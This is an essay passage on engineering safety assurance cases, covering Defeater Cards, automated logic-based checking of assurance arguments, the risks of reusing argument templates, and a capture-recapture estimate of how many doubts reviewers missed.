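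### A record that outlasts the reviewer

A short label on a diagram rarely explains why an earlier reviewer dismissed a doubt. The form in *Defeater Cards* reflects 16 documentation criteria that its researchers drew from 46 papers and their own experience. Apart from basic details such as the version, date and status, each card answers six questions:

- What claim or evidence does the defeater challenge, and how did it come to light?
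- Why is it credible, what does it assume, and how serious could it be?
- Who examined it, with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise, and how often?
- Where in the system and its surroundings does it apply?
- How will the developers monitor or fix it, how good is the fix, and what risk remains?

The most detailed vehicle example concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and must detect other aircraft by combining radio position reports, radar and a camera. In some conditions the sensors disagree, and the drone switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it. In the safety case, the combination of sensors had counted as redundancy, but the card records that poor calibration can make the sensors' errors reinforce one another.

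The card also shows that a complete form can contain weak reasoning. According to the card, the drone was more than 1.5 seconds late in taking evasive action in two of eight test flights, and this broke a two-second limit. But a delay of 1.6 seconds would not by itself break that limit. Elsewhere the card gives the problem's frequency as 15 per cent of 100 missions, without explaining how the two sets of flights are related. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would help with glare but not with the radar clutter also listed as a cause. The status is still "open", which seems right. A reviewer can raise these objections because the card puts the relevant details together, but filling in the fields did not resolve them.

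The other worked card describes a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical steps. Laboratory tests had shown that its timing depended on concentrations and reaction rates that the original argument treated as ideal. The researchers published 12 more cards covering seven systems. These examples show that people can use the form in different fields, but no independent group has tested whether it makes reviews faster or more accurate, and the researchers leave user studies to future work.

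Cards also take time to write. Each has 24 fields, and software could mostly fill in the six that cover basic details. Engineers would have to complete the rest by hand, which comes to more than 1,000 fields for the 59 defeaters in the defence templates. *Defeater Cards* accepts that teams must trade completeness against effort, and recommends starting with systems that change and whose developers and maintainers belong to different teams. A self-driving car with frequent updates could fit that description.

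More paperwork can also create false confidence. The paper describes "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out serious doubts or fills the record with minor ones to make the case look robust. For example, many well-written cards about camera mounts would not make up for a missing card about pedestrians in the dark. The suggested safeguards include outside reviewers and searches of failure logs, both of which add to the work.

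### What software can check

Keeping a large case consistent is a more promising task for automation. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a father who wants to know whether Tim, a student, can safely drive his son to a football game. The case claims that Tim has never had an accident, but one of the testimonials praising his driving mentions a minor collision that was never officially recorded. The case also omits the condition of Tim's car.

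Their software can detect both kinds of problem once an engineer has labelled each statement in the case with an object, a property and an environment, such as "Tim", "accident-free" and "public roads". The software converts these labels into a logic program, a set of facts and rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. One rule might be that nobody can be both accident-free and involved in a collision, and another that a safe journey requires a roadworthy car. The program then tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, it lists the missing support or unresolved defeater that blocked the derivation.

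The father still has to decide whether a scrape in a car park matters and whether the person who wrote the testimonial is honest. Someone also has to think of the rule about the car, because without it the software would not look for evidence about the brakes. If one engineer writes "accident-free" and another writes "no collisions", the program will treat these as unrelated properties unless a rule connects them.

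Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated the checks on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone. One check found that the case did not show the security assessment was complete. They also checked for unresolved defeaters, contradictory properties and conflicts between reusable arguments. They report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate aviation and nuclear cases, but give no figures for the errors found or the time saved.

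For a self-driving car, checks like these could be most useful after an update. If a new test report covered only dry roads while the main claim still included rain, the software could flag the mismatch whenever someone changed the case. It could not determine whether the images labelled "rain" resembled rain in the city where the car would drive. It would also miss any doubt the developers described only in the accompanying text. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using that text to keep diagrams readable, which may make the case harder for software to check.

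### Reusing an argument without reusing its blind spots

Reuse could save more labour than any of these tools. Assurance 2.0 lets engineers write a "theory", a self-contained argument for a particular method such as static analysis, and use it in many cases. Reviewers can examine the general reasoning once, and each project must then show that it meets the theory's conditions. The software by Murugesan and colleagues can check that no required claim is missing. According to Stroud, Adelard's current method includes these theories and guidance on choosing between the five CAE blocks.

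A template can be designed to replace more or less of its user's thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues compare two extremes. A legal template for a will needs only names and other details, because a lawyer has already done the thinking. A blank report in Microsoft Word provides a standard layout and leaves the content to the writer. They intended their own templates as scaffolding to help engineers develop and explain their understanding. An engineer in a hurry could still fill them in like the will template, replacing "sensor" with a product name and copying the suggested answers.

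A general template entry can miss the doubt that matters. The defence templates, for example, list insufficiently diverse data and oversensitive guards as separate defeaters. SMIRK's developers could have answered the first by pointing to the eight simulated people, and the second by pointing to the good overall results with the monitor. Neither answer would have revealed how often the monitor rejected the construction worker. Finding that required connecting the two entries and examining the results for each person. Users may also copy a template's example values along with its structure, as SMIRK's developers did when they borrowed their 93 per cent requirement from an AMLAS example.

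Templates can also influence the search for doubts. At the defence workshops, every defeater the experts raised about requirements fitted somewhere in the existing case. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as some assurance that the structure is sound. It could also mean that people who had seen the structure mostly thought of doubts that fitted it.

A developer could test for this by asking a second group to list doubts about the actual vehicle before seeing any template. The overlap between the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many doubts both groups had missed, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one group finds 40 defeaters, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the groups worked independently and every defeater was equally easy to find, the estimated total is:

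40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the groups have found 50 defeaters, so about ten remain. If both groups had started from the same template, their lists would probably overlap more. With an overlap of 28, the estimated total would fall to about 43, and the developers would conclude that they had found nearly all of them.
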